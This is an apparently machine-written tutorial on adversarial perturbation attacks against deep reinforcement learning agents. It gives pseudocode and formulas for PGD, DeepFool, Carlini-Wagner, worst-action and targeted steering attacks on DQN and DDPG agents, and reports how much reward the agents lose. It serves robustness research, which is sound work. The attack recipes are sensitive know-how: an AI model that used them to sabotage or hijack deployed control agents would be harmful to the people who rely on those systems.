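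Papers differ on whether these are two methods or one. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) treats them as the same. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes them because PGD starts from a random point in the ball and projects back onto the ball instead of clipping. For an l-infinity ball, clipping each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value is the projection, so of these two differences, only the random start remains.

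*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) writes out the l2 update. Applied to a DQN, with pixel values between 0 and 1, it looks like this:

```
input: true state s, Q-network, radius r, step size α, number of steps K

a* = action with the highest Q-value at s
δ  = 0, or a random point in the ball (clipped so that s + δ is in range)
repeat K times:
    g = gradient of J at s + δ
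    δ = δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂                  (normalised step)
    if ‖δ‖₂ > r:  δ = δ · r / ‖δ‖₂        (rescaling onto the ball)
    δ = clip(s + δ, 0, 1) − s             (valid pixel values)
    if the best action at s + δ is not a*:  return s + δ
return "no perturbation found"
```

In the two-action example with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $r = 0.12$, the attack starts from $\delta = 0$. The first step halves the gap to 0.025. The second step increases the perturbation's length to 0.10, where the two actions tie. The third step would increase the length to 0.15, past $r$, so the attack scales the perturbation back to 0.12, and the agent switches to $a_2$.

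Rescaling moves a perturbation outside the l2 ball to the nearest point in the ball, because the shortest way back is straight towards the centre. Once the perturbation reaches the surface, further steps move it along the surface towards higher loss. The attacker therefore benefits from choosing a total step length $K\alpha$ well above the radius $r$, so that some steps remain after the perturbation reaches the surface.

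Clipping the pixels to the valid range afterwards keeps the perturbation inside the ball, because the true state is already in that range and clipping only moves pixels closer to their original values. But clipping can make the perturbation shorter than the ball allows. A black pixel can't get darker, for example, and much of an Atari screen may be black. If $\delta$ has length $r$ and clipping removes half of its squared length, the remaining perturbation has a length of about $0.71r$. Later steps can recover some of this length by changing the other pixels more.

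Attackers can adapt the procedure to other norms by changing the step and the projection. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives both for l-infinity, l2 and l1. Projecting onto an l1 ball requires a separate short algorithm.

The version that *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* uses against DQNs differs from the l2 procedure in several ways.

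| | l2 procedure above | l-infinity attack on DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $s$, or a random point in the ball | $s$ |
| One step | $\alpha\, g / \lVert g\rVert_2$ | $(\varepsilon/K)\,\text{sign}(g)$ |
| Return to the ball | Rescale $\delta$ to length $r$ | Not needed |
| Budget | $r$ for the whole observation | 1/255 for each pixel |

The l-infinity attack raises the softmax cross-entropy, typically with a step size of $\varepsilon/K$. No pixel can then move by more than $\varepsilon$ in $K$ steps, so the attack never has to project. But if a pixel's gradient has the opposite sign in one step of a ten-step attack, the pixel ends up at $0.8\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon$, and the attack has no steps left to make up the difference. Larger steps followed by clipping would avoid this.

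Another refinement is momentum, which Dong and colleagues added to the iterated attack on image classifiers in 2018. The attacker steps along a running total of past gradients rather than the latest gradient alone, which smooths out erratic changes in direction. Korkmaz's 2020 variant for reinforcement learning uses Nesterov momentum, in which the attacker computes each gradient a little further along the direction of the running total. The variant then makes every step the same l2 length. Korkmaz later ran it with a decay factor of 0.1, so a gradient counts for a tenth as much after one further step and a hundredth after two. Past gradients count for so little that the attack should behave much like the one without momentum.

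### The smallest perturbation that changes the action

In the two-action example, dividing the gap by the gradient norm gave the exact distance to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this calculation into an attack on image classifiers by repeating it. For a DQN, the attacker computes the following estimate for every action $b$ other than $a^*$, where $G_b(s') = Q(s',a^*) - Q(s',b)$ is the gap at the current observation:

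$$\text{distance to } b \approx \frac{G_b(s')}{\|\nabla G_b(s')\|_2}$$

The attacker picks the action with the smallest estimate and moves the observation to where the linear approximation puts the boundary:

$$s' \leftarrow s' - \frac{G_b(s')}{\|\nabla G_b(s')\|_2^2}\,\nabla G_b(s')$$

If the agent still prefers $a^*$, the attacker repeats the calculation from the new point. The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

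The closest boundary doesn't always belong to the second-best action. Suppose we add a third action to the example, with a gap of 0.08 and a gradient norm of 1.6. Its boundary is 0.05 away, compared with 0.1 for $a_2$. The attacker could induce this worse action with a smaller perturbation because the network's estimate of it is more sensitive to the observation.

Repeating the estimate matters when the gap doesn't shrink linearly. Suppose the gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$ at a distance $t$ along the attacker's path is $0.05 - 0.5t + 0.8t^2$. The first estimate of the distance is still 0.1, but the gap there is 0.008, so the agent hasn't switched actions. The next two estimates are 0.1235 and 0.1250, and the true distance is 0.125. A one-step attack with a budget of 0.12 would have changed the action if the gap had been linear, but here it narrowly fails.

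Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The search can end exactly on the boundary, where the two actions tie. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that the attack therefore multiplies the final perturbation by a constant slightly greater than 1 to move the observation across the boundary. Each step moves toward the boundary that appears closest at the time, so the total perturbation may not be the smallest possible, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the perturbations were very small in practice.

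Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, approached the same problem by adding the size of the perturbation to the function they minimized. If we use Q-values in place of the classifier's raw outputs, their l2 attack solves

$$\min_{s'}\; \|s'-s\|_2^2 + c\,f(s'), \qquad f(s') = \max\left(Q(s',a^*) - \max_{b\ne a^*}Q(s',b),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term keeps the observation close to the true state, and the second rewards closing the gap. The constant $c$ sets their relative weight. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ is the lead that the new action should have over $a^*$, and increasing the lead beyond $\kappa$ brings no further benefit. Because this loss uses the gap directly, it avoids the rounding problem of the softmax.

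The two-action example shows the effect of $c$. At a distance $d$ along the best direction, the function is $d^2 + c(0.05 - 0.5d)$ until the gap reaches zero, with its minimum at $d = 0.25c$. With $c = 0.2$, the minimum is at 0.05, halfway to the boundary, so the attack fails. With $c = 0.4$, it is at 0.1, exactly on the boundary. Setting $\kappa = 0.01$ and $c$ to at least 0.48 moves the minimum to 0.12, which gives the same perturbation as the one-step attack.

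The right value of $c$ depends on the network and the observation, so the attacker finds it by a form of binary search. In a test on an image classifier, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations.

The method also keeps pixels in range without clipping. *Torchattacks* (2020), the report on a software library of attacks, describes how the attacker writes each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and searches over $w$. The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so any $w$ produces a valid pixel. This suits Atari screens less well than photographs, because a pixel's sensitivity to $w$ falls to zero as the pixel approaches black or white. An exactly black pixel would need an infinite $w$, so the software has to start it slightly above zero.

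Korkmaz has used this approach extensively against agents trained with Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces the overestimation of Q-values. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) uses the constrained form, which seeks the observation closest to $s$ at which a different action has the highest Q-value. The 2022 paper uses the weighted form, with $c$ multiplying a version of the network's training loss. Korkmaz also tests an elastic-net variant, which Chen and colleagues developed for image classifiers. It adds the l1 norm to the function being minimized, so that the perturbation is concentrated on fewer pixels.

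A minimum-distance attack can also supply the direction for a fixed-budget attack. Korkmaz computes the perturbation, divides it by its l2 norm and multiplies it by a bound chosen so that random noise of the same l2 norm hardly affects the agent's score. Any large loss must therefore come from the perturbation's direction.

A single minimum-distance search covers every budget, because if it finds a perturbation of length 0.1, the attack works for any $r$ of at least 0.1. But the search can take a lot of computing time. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen ran a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack for up to 30,000 iterations to find perturbations that would also evade a detector. At 1.3 milliseconds per gradient step, the speed that Tekgul and colleagues measured for a one-step attack, 30,000 iterations would take 39 seconds for a single frame. A researcher can use such a search to measure an agent's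 weaknesses, but it is far too slow for an attacker in a live game.

### Converting one budget into another

Huang and colleagues converted an l-infinity budget to an l2 budget by multiplying it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The table shows the results for three input shapes, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Input | $d$ | $\sqrt{d}$ | l2 norm for ε = 0.001 | l2 norm for ε = 1/255 | l2 norm for ε = 0.01 |
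|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 84 by 84 frame | 7,056 | 84 | 0.084 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Stack of four 84 by 84 frames | 28,224 | 168 | 0.168 | 0.66 | 1.68 |
| One full Atari screen in colour | 100,800 | 317 | 0.317 | 1.25 | 3.17 |

Readers should check the input shape before converting another paper's budget. The Atari agents in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, for example, trained without frame stacking, so for an 84 by 84 frame the attack budget of 1/255 converts to 0.33 rather than 0.66.

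The numerical value of a budget also depends on the pixel scale. Madry and colleagues give a budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits, with pixels between 0 and 1, and 8 for small colour photographs, with pixels between 0 and 255. On the 0-to-255 scale, Huang and colleagues' l2 budget of 0.168 becomes 42.8.

Correctly converting an l-infinity budget to an l2 budget doesn't make the two equivalent, because the l2 ball contains the whole l-infinity ball and also lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels.

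After the conversion, the l2 attacker is therefore at least as strong as the sign attacker, and may be much stronger. To a first approximation, the l2 step raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2$ and the sign step raises it by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. These increases are equal if every pixel has a gradient of the same size. If only one pixel in a hundred affects the loss, and the gradients of those pixels are the same size, the l2 step raises the loss ten times as much as the sign step.

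### When the search fails

All of these attacks need a useful gradient, which the unsoftened DQN policy does not provide. The gradient can also be zero only at the starting point. For agents with continuous actions, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* looks for the observation that changes the policy's output the most. At $s$ the change is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero. Ordinary gradient steps would never leave $s$, so one of the paper's solutions adds random noise to the steps.

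A defence can also make gradients useless without making the agent safer, a problem called gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. The network's output becomes flat or jagged around $s$, so gradient steps fail to find an observation that changes the action, even though one lies nearby. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) names masking and badly chosen settings as reasons gradient attacks return poor solutions. It lists AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and needs little tuning, among the methods researchers developed in response.

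When a loss has no useful gradient, the attacker can sometimes substitute the gradient of a similar function. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen had to do this to attack their own detector, which uses the sign of a gradient. The sign function is flat except at zero, where it jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They used the sign function to compute the loss and a smooth approximation to compute the loss's gradient. They also tried using a smooth function for both, which made the loss fully differentiable, but this attack performed significantly worse.

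More often, the gradient exists but is accurate only over a short distance. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found evidence of this in Double DQN agents. They added small random perturbations to ordinary observations and to adversarial ones, and measured the change in loss. If the linear approximation were accurate, the changes would average to zero in both cases. The two averages were clearly different, so the loss must curve appreciably even over these short distances.

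Curvature can make an attack along a straight line fail at any budget. If the gap along the attacker's path in the earlier example were $0.05 - 0.5t + 1.5t^2$, it would never fall below 0.008, so no step along that line would succeed, though a step in another direction might.

An attack can also stop too soon. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, notes that strong PGD attacks may need up to thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately. Evaluations of DQN agents have often used far fewer. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* used 10 steps for most of its Atari results. Using 50 steps on its most robust agents didn't lower their rewards any further. This check is useful, but both attacks start from the same point and increase the same loss, so both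 could miss the same harmful perturbations.

Finally, the search may climb to a point where every small move lowers the loss, although a better point exists elsewhere in the ball. The usual remedy is to restart from several random points. *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (2023) describes an implementation of Carlini and Wagner's attack that picks its starting points from a ball around the original input. The radius of that ball is the distance to the closest adversarial example so far, so it shrinks whenever the attack finds a closer one. Restarts make the search less likely to miss a better point, but they don't guarantee that it will find one.

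A failed attack therefore does not prove that the ball contains no harmful perturbation. That requires a proof that covers every observation in the ball. The size of the smallest perturbation an attacker finds is only an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary.

The agents that withstood the 50-step attack were trained with SA-DQN, which is designed to keep the agent's action the same throughout the l-infinity ball of radius 1/255. Korkmaz attacked agents trained with a Double DQN version of the same method, using Carlini and Wagner's formulation instead of PGD, and found perturbations smaller than 1/255 that changed the agents' actions. This is consistent with the earlier scores, because an agent can change its action in some states without losing the game. An unchanged score under PGD was therefore not evidence of unchanged actions.

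A successful attack is much easier to verify, because anyone with the network can confirm that the perturbation is within the budget, the pixels are valid and the action has changed. But Korkmaz notes that there is no ground truth for the right action in a given state, so there is no reason to assume in advance that the new action is worse for the agent.

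## Which wrong action does the attack aim for?

An attack that only makes the agent switch to some other action may do little damage, because the new action may be almost as good as the old one. The Q-network ranks every action, so an attacker with access to it can try to induce the action with the lowest Q-value. The attacker can also choose an action for its own reasons, regardless of its Q-value.

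### Three aims and their loss functions

All three attacks can use the softmax probabilities $\pi(a \mid s')$. They differ in which action's probability the attacker changes, and in which direction.

| Aim | Loss | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: any action except $a^*$ | $-\log \pi(a^* \mid s')$ | Maximise |
| Worst action: $a_w = \arg\min_a Q(s,a)$ | $-\log \pi(a_w \mid s')$ | Minimise |
| Targeted: an action $a_t$ of the attacker's choice | $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s')$ | Minimise |

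The attacker computes $a^*$ and $a_w$ at the true state before the search begins. The worst-action loss is the targeted loss with $a_w$ as the target. If the agent has only two actions, the untargeted and worst-action losses give the same gradient step, because lowering one action's probability raises the other's.

With three actions, the aims can come apart. Suppose we add a third action to the earlier example:

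$$Q(a_1) = 0.3x + 0.4y, \qquad Q(a_2) = 0.30, \qquad Q(a_3) = 1.25 - 2.4x$$

The true state is still $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the l2 budget is still 0.12. The table shows the true state and two perturbed observations, both exactly 0.12 away from it.

| Observation | $Q(a_1)$ | $Q(a_2)$ | $Q(a_3)$ | Action taken | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), true state | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.050 | $a_1$ | 0 |
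| (0.428, 0.404) | 0.290 | 0.300 | 0.223 | $a_2$ | 0.05 |
| (0.38, 0.5) | 0.314 | 0.300 | 0.338 | $a_3$ | 0.30 |

With the same budget, the attacker can cost the agent 0.05 or six times as much.

An untargeted attack could induce either action. A single gradient step on the softmax loss with temperature $T = 1$ induces $a_3$, because the steep slope of $Q(a_3)$ dominates the gradient. With $T = 0.01$, nearly all the weight goes to the runner-up, $a_2$, so the same attack induces that action instead.

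Aiming for the worst action can also fail. The closest observation that induces $a_3$ is 0.110 from the true state, compared with 0.100 for $a_2$. With a budget of 0.105, an attacker cannot induce $a_3$ but can induce $a_2$, which makes the agent lose 0.05. An attacker with enough time could try each action in turn, starting with the lowest Q-value, and keep the first perturbation that works.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the exact condition for a successful worst-action attack. The perturbed observation $s'$ must lie in the ball and satisfy

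$$\arg\max_a Q(s',a) = \arg\min_a Q(s,a)$$

For a small ball, there may be no such observation.

### The worst-action attack of Pattanaik and colleagues

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) defined an adversarial attack as any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take its worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value in its current state. They pointed out that image classifiers have no equivalent "worst" label. They assumed that training had brought the Q-values close to optimal, but acknowledged that nobody had proved this happens in general for deep networks.

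Oddly, the definition excludes a perturbation that makes the agent take the second-worst action, unless it also raises the probability of the worst one. If "probability" means the softmax probability, the definition also includes a perturbation that raises the worst action's probability from 0.01 to 0.02, even though a trained DQN would behave as before.

Their theorem states that the attacker should minimise the cross-entropy between the agent's softmax policy and a distribution $P$ that puts all its weight on the worst action:

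$$J(s') = -\sum_i P(a_i)\log\pi(a_i \mid s') = -\log\pi(a_w \mid s')$$

The printed condition for $P(a_i) = 1$, "$a_w = 1$", is a misprint for $a_i = a_w$. Minimising $J$ maximises $\pi(a_w \mid s')$ because only the term for $a_w$ remains in the sum and the logarithm increases with its argument.

They tested several attacks on trained agents. The simplest uses no gradients at all:

1. Draw a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 for each coordinate, multiply it by the attack magnitude $\varepsilon$, and add it to the true state.
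2. Find the action the agent would take at this perturbed observation.
3. Look up the value of that action at the true state, using the target network.
4. Repeat $n$ times and keep the observation whose action has the lowest value.

This is much stronger than ordinary noise because in steps 3 and 4 the attacker tries many perturbations and shows the agent only the most harmful one.

Their gradient attack uses the same check but replaces the random directions with one computed from the gradient. The attacker takes the gradient of $J$ at the true state, divides it by its l2 norm, and tries $n$ random distances in the opposite direction. Of the observations tried, it again keeps the one that makes the agent choose the action with the lowest value at the true state. Trying several distances helps because a longer step can overshoot the region where the agent takes a bad action.

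A third version follows the gradient for $n$ steps and uses whatever observation it reaches, without comparing the values of the actions along the way.

### Do the attacks respect the l2 bound?

Pattanaik and colleagues state that they bounded the noise in l2 throughout. Their printed algorithms don't quite do this.

The sampling attack draws from an l-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around the true state, which is a box extending $\varepsilon/2$ on each side. The corners of the box are $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sqrt{d}$ from the centre in l2, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The box therefore fits inside the l2 ball of radius $\varepsilon$ only in tasks where $d \leq 4$.

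| Task | Coordinates | l2 distance to a corner | Inside the l2 ball? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | 0.71ε | Yes |
| CartPole | 4 | ε | Yes, just |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 11 | 1.66ε | No |
| Atari, four frames | 28,224 | 84ε | No |

The box stays within the bound in CartPole and Mountain Car, the two tasks used to compare attacks. The attack searches only about a fifth of the ball in CartPole and a third in Mountain Car. But using the same algorithm on Atari would mean using a budget far larger than the stated one.

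The gradient attack has a different problem. Its algorithm lists $\varepsilon$ as an input but never uses it. The random distance lies between 0 and 1, so the perturbation can have any l2 length up to 1, which is the full range of a coordinate in the tasks as Pattanaik and colleagues had scaled them. They probably meant to multiply the distance by $\varepsilon$, which would satisfy the l2 bound exactly. Their code presumably did something like this, since they plotted results against attack magnitude. But *Supplementary for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also prints the step without $\varepsilon$.

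### CartPole and Mountain Car

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. In Mountain Car, the agent drives a weak car up a hill and loses 1 for every step it takes, up to a limit of 500. The observations are a few physical measurements, such as position and speed. These were chosen over images because earlier attacks had all used images, whose many pixels may make agents unusually easy to fool.

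Pattanaik and colleagues attacked small Double DQN agents. The CartPole network had three layers of 16 units and was trained for 50,000 steps, while the Mountain Car network had two layers of 100 units and was trained for 40,000. They reported that the gradient attack reduced the reward most, followed by random sampling. Both reduced it more than either the version that follows the gradient without checking or Huang and colleagues' untargeted attack.

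The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the worst-action loss. The two most successful attacks tried many perturbations and checked which action each would induce. One of them, random sampling, doesn't use the new loss, yet it still beat the unchecked gradient method. CartPole also has only two actions, so "any other action" is always "the worst action". The untargeted loss and the worst-action loss therefore give the same direction, and any difference between the attacks must have another cause. A fairer test would have allowed Huang and colleagues' attack the same number of tries and the same check.

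The small number of coordinates also helps random sampling, because a few dozen samples can cover a box with two or four dimensions reasonably well, but not one with thousands. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) reports that random noise didn't work against its agents, and lists the dimensions of the state and the action space among the differences between the two settings. However, it describes the attack only as adding noise, without the selection step that makes sampling dangerous.

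Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked agents that used radial basis functions instead of a deep network. These agents compute Q-values as a weighted sum of smooth bumps, each centred on a point in the state space. They withstood the attacks better than the Double DQN agents. The researchers suggest that a deep network with the usual activation function is piecewise linear and may be "jerky", so that a small change in the observation can change the action.

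That may be right, but the bump-based agents were also very coarse, with each coordinate divided into only three bins in CartPole and four in Mountain Car. The experiment can't separate the effect of smoothness from that of coarseness. Pattanaik and colleagues also scaled each agent's reward so that 1 meant its average reward without an attack, so the results don't show whether the bump-based agents played equally well before they were attacked.

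### Is the worst-action attack optimal?

The attack is optimal according to the theorem, but raising an action's softmax probability doesn't necessarily give it the highest Q-value, so the agent may not take it.

The three-action example shows this when $a_2$ is the target and $T = 1$. Within the ball of radius 0.12, the observation that gives $a_2$ its highest softmax probability is about $(0.612, 0.457)$. The Q-values there are 0.366, 0.300 and −0.219, so the agent still takes $a_1$. The probability of $a_2$ has risen from 0.353 to 0.375, but only because the Q-value of $a_3$ is much lower.

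At $(0.428, 0.404)$, where the agent does take $a_2$, that probability is 0.343, lower than at the true state. So even a perfect search for the minimum of this loss would miss a perturbation that works. The worst-action loss is the same function with a different target, so it can fail in the same way.

An action with a softmax probability above one half must have the highest Q-value. With $n$ actions, an action with a probability below $1/n$ can't have the highest Q-value. Between those values (0.056 and 0.5 for 18 actions), the probability alone doesn't determine whether the action has the highest Q-value. A lower temperature reduces this mismatch between an action's probability and whether the agent takes it. The attack can also directly maximise the target action's lead, $Q(s',a_t) - \max_{b \ne a_t} Q(s',b)$, which is positive exactly when the agent takes the target action.

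The 2019 supplement corrects the misprint, adds a temperature to the softmax and gives a longer proof of optimality. The proof assumes that minimising the loss gives the worst action a probability of exactly 1, but a softmax over finite Q-values never reaches 1, and a small ball may contain no observation that comes close. The supplement more convincingly criticises the untargeted loss for ignoring how the remaining probability is divided among the other actions, which means the attack may lead to a fairly harmless one.

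Even a perturbation that does induce the action with the lowest Q-value may not be the most damaging choice, because $Q^*(s,a)$ takes no account of later attacks. Suppose the agent's best action is worth 10 and it has two alternatives:

- Action A is worth 5, and the attacker can do no further harm afterwards.
- Action B is worth 7, but it leads to a state where the attacker can cost the agent another 4.

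The worst-action attack chooses A and leaves the agent with 5. An attacker that looked further ahead would choose B and leave it with 3. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call the first kind of attack myopic. By their definition, an attack method has an optimal formulation only if, for any task, agent and budget, every solution to its objective minimises the agent's total expected reward. They prove that existing heuristic attacks can fail to find the strongest attacker.

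The method also relies on the Q-network's estimates for low-ranked actions, which are probably its least accurate. A trained agent seldom takes the action it ranks last, so it has little experience of what happens next. Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates also favours actions whose estimates are too low, just as choosing the highest leads to overestimation in DQN training. If two actions are worth 4 and 3 but the network estimates 2.5 and 3.2, the attacker aims for the first, which is less harmful. An untargeted attack relies on the weaker assumption that the agent's preferred action is a good one.

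Despite these objections, the worst-action attack does what an attacker would want if the Q-values are accurate, the perturbation can make the agent choose the worst action, and only the current step matters.

### Value the action at the true state

Pattanaik and colleagues extended the attack to agents with continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. Their example was DDPG, an algorithm that trains an actor network, which maps an observation to an action $\pi(s)$, and a critic network, which estimates the Q-value of any state-action pair. The attacker uses the critic's gradient to find an observation that leads the actor to a bad action, because it can't list the Q-values of infinitely many actions and pick the lowest.

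*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* identifies a mistake in how they did this. The two versions differ in a single symbol:

$$\text{original: } \nabla_{s'}\,Q(s', \pi(s')) \qquad\qquad \text{corrected: } \nabla_{s'}\,Q(s, \pi(s'))$$

In the original, the actor chooses an action from the perturbed observation, and the critic values that action as if the perturbed observation were the true state. The attacker can therefore lower the critic's output by making the state look worse, without changing the agent's action. But the environment is still in state $s$, so the attack harms the agent only if it changes the action.

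Following the original gradient can leave the agent's action unchanged, as an invented example shows. A car observes its fuel level $f$ and the direction $b$ to its goal, and chooses a steering angle $a$. Suppose the critic is $Q = f - (a-b)^2$ and the actor steers slightly off course, with $\pi = b + 0.1$. Substituting the actor into the critic gives $f - 0.01$, so the original gradient points entirely along the fuel reading. With an l2 budget of 0.12, the attacker lowers that reading by 0.12, which lowers the critic's output by 0.12 but doesn't change the steering.

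The corrected gradient points along $b$ instead. The attacker raises the observed direction by 0.12, so the car's steering error grows from 0.1 to 0.22. The true Q-value falls by $0.22^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.038$.

The original algorithm evaluates each candidate action at the true state when it picks among its $n$ tries. It would therefore discard the useless fuel perturbation, but it would have no better one to use instead. The attack on discrete actions doesn't have this flaw, because it chooses the worst action at the true state before computing the gradient.

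In the 2020 paper, the corrected form was more successful, but it still depends on an accurate critic. Some algorithms, such as PPO, have a critic that estimates the value of a state, $V(s)$, but not of individual actions. A common substitute is to look for an observation $s'$ with a low $V(s')$. This repeats the mistake of making the state look bad rather than making the agent act badly. With an l-infinity budget of 0.05, this substitute only lowered a PPO agent's average reward from 4,620 to 4,589 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot.

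The paper's alternative, Robust Sarsa, learns a new critic for the fixed agent by observing its behaviour. It penalises sharp changes in the critic's output when the action changes slightly, because these would give misleading gradients. With this critic and the corrected formula, the attack reduced the same agent's reward to 914. The comparison changes both the formula and the critic, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

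### Making one agent follow another

A targeted attacker can aim for a different action at every step, and a second policy can supply those actions. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a deceptive policy meant to produce the worst-case agent. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes attackers who lure the agent into a dangerous state.

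Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, tested whether this kind of control is possible. They attacked DQN agents playing Space Invaders and made them imitate Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. Using a better player as the target makes success easy to recognise. Random interference would lower the agent's score, so a score close to Rainbow's suggests that the attacker controls the agent.

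The attacker changed only the newest frame at each step. With an l2 budget of about 0.49 per frame (pixels from 0 to 1), the attack brought the DQN agents close to Rainbow's average score. They scored best when more than 95% of their actions matched Rainbow's. An untargeted attack needed only roughly a seventh of that budget, an l2 norm of at most 0.07, to reduce a DQN agent to the level of random play. A single gradient step could stop the agent from taking its preferred action, but it wasn't accurate enough to induce a particular one.

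Taking several gradient steps for every frame may be too slow during a live game. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020), in *CopyCAT*, avoided this by computing one perturbation, or mask, for each action in advance. The mask $\delta_a$ should make the agent take action $a$ whatever is on the screen. To find it, the attacker records 10,000 observations of the agent playing and maximises the average of

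$$\log \pi(a \mid o + \delta_a, \text{earlier frames}) - \alpha\|\delta_a\|_2 \qquad \text{with } \|\delta_a\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

where $o$ is the newest frame. The limit on each pixel is strict, while $\alpha$ sets the strength of a penalty on the l2 norm. (The printed formula adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which would reward larger masks. The reported results fit subtraction.)

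During play, the attacker runs the target policy on the true observation, looks up the mask for the action the policy chooses, and adds that mask to the newest frame. This requires no gradients and only one stored mask per action.

Hussenot and colleagues again made DQN agents follow Rainbow's policy, in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. They tested five separately trained DQN agents for 80 games each. The agents consistently followed Rainbow's policy at l-infinity budgets of 0.04 or more with a weak l2 penalty. CopyCAT could make them take more than 99% of the intended actions and raise their scores to Rainbow's level.

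A targeted attack with a single sign step per frame induced at most about 75% of the intended actions in Space Invaders, and it didn't match Rainbow's score in any of the games. In one setting, CopyCAT induced 85% of the intended actions but the score still fell short of Rainbow's, so a few wrong moves can evidently undo many right ones.

The l2 penalty made the masks much smaller than the pixel limit required. For Space Invaders, a mask that makes the agent do nothing had an l2 norm of 0.78 with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, while a sign step with the same $\varepsilon$ has a norm of 2.52.

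The comparison shows that a carefully optimised fixed mask can beat a single-step perturbation computed for each frame. Hussenot and colleagues left out PGD because it would be too slow for real-time use, so the comparison doesn't show whether fixed masks beat it too. When they attacked untrained DQNs with random weights, the single-step attack did at least as well as CopyCAT at making the network follow Rainbow, which suggests that training makes an agent somewhat harder to steer.

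CopyCAT also had an effect in Air Raid without access to the agent's weights, but it was weaker than with full access. The attacker computed 100 candidate masks per action on four other DQNs, then queried the real agent to find which worked best.

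## How much reward do agents lose, and must the attacker know the network?

An attacker with full access to an undefended DQN can reduce its score in some Atari games to the minimum possible by changing each pixel by at most one grey level. An attacker without access to the network usually does less damage, but often still enough to ruin the agent's score. Most of the evidence comes from l-infinity attacks on a small number of trained agents.

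### Four games, three training algorithms and three norms

Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained some agents with DQN and others with TRPO and A3C, two algorithms that adjust the agent's policy directly. Unlike a DQN agent, a TRPO or A3C agent draws its action at random, using probabilities from its network. All the agents had the same network design, with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 256 units.

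Five agents were trained for each game and algorithm, each from different random starting weights. At most three were kept, all scoring within 80% of the best. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, produced only one agent that met this threshold. The attacker computed each perturbation with a single gradient step, and each reported score is an average over ten games.

The attacks substantially lowered scores in every game and for every algorithm. With an l-infinity budget of 0.001, many agents lost half their score or more. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially under l-infinity attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Kos and Song published similar results in the same year, comparing the attacks with random noise.

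DQN agents may be more fragile because they don't randomize their actions. Suppose a perturbation changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.48 and 0.52. An agent that samples its actions from these probabilities behaves almost as before, while an agent that always takes the most probable action switches to the other one every time. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the algorithms differ in other ways and each combination had only one to three agents.

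Huang and colleagues report their l2 results only in graphs, so the exact losses are not available. The nearest figure comes from Hussenot and colleagues, who reduced a DQN agent to random play in Space Invaders using perturbations with an l2 norm of at most 0.07 per frame.

At the same $\varepsilon$, the l1 attack lowered scores the most, but it was also allowed perturbations with a much larger l2 norm than the l2 attack was. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the l1 attacker can change the observation by a total of 28.2, which is enough to turn 28 black pixels white. That perturbation has an l2 norm of about 5.3, while the l2 attacker is limited to 0.168. The l1 result therefore shows that changing a few pixels by a large amount is effective, but not that l1 attacks are better than l2 attacks with the same l2 norm.

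### Total losses under a ten-step attack

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* reports much larger losses for undefended Double DQN agents. The attacker had full access to the network and used ten-step PGD with an l-infinity budget of 1/255. The scores are averages over 50 games.

| Game | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
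| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 |
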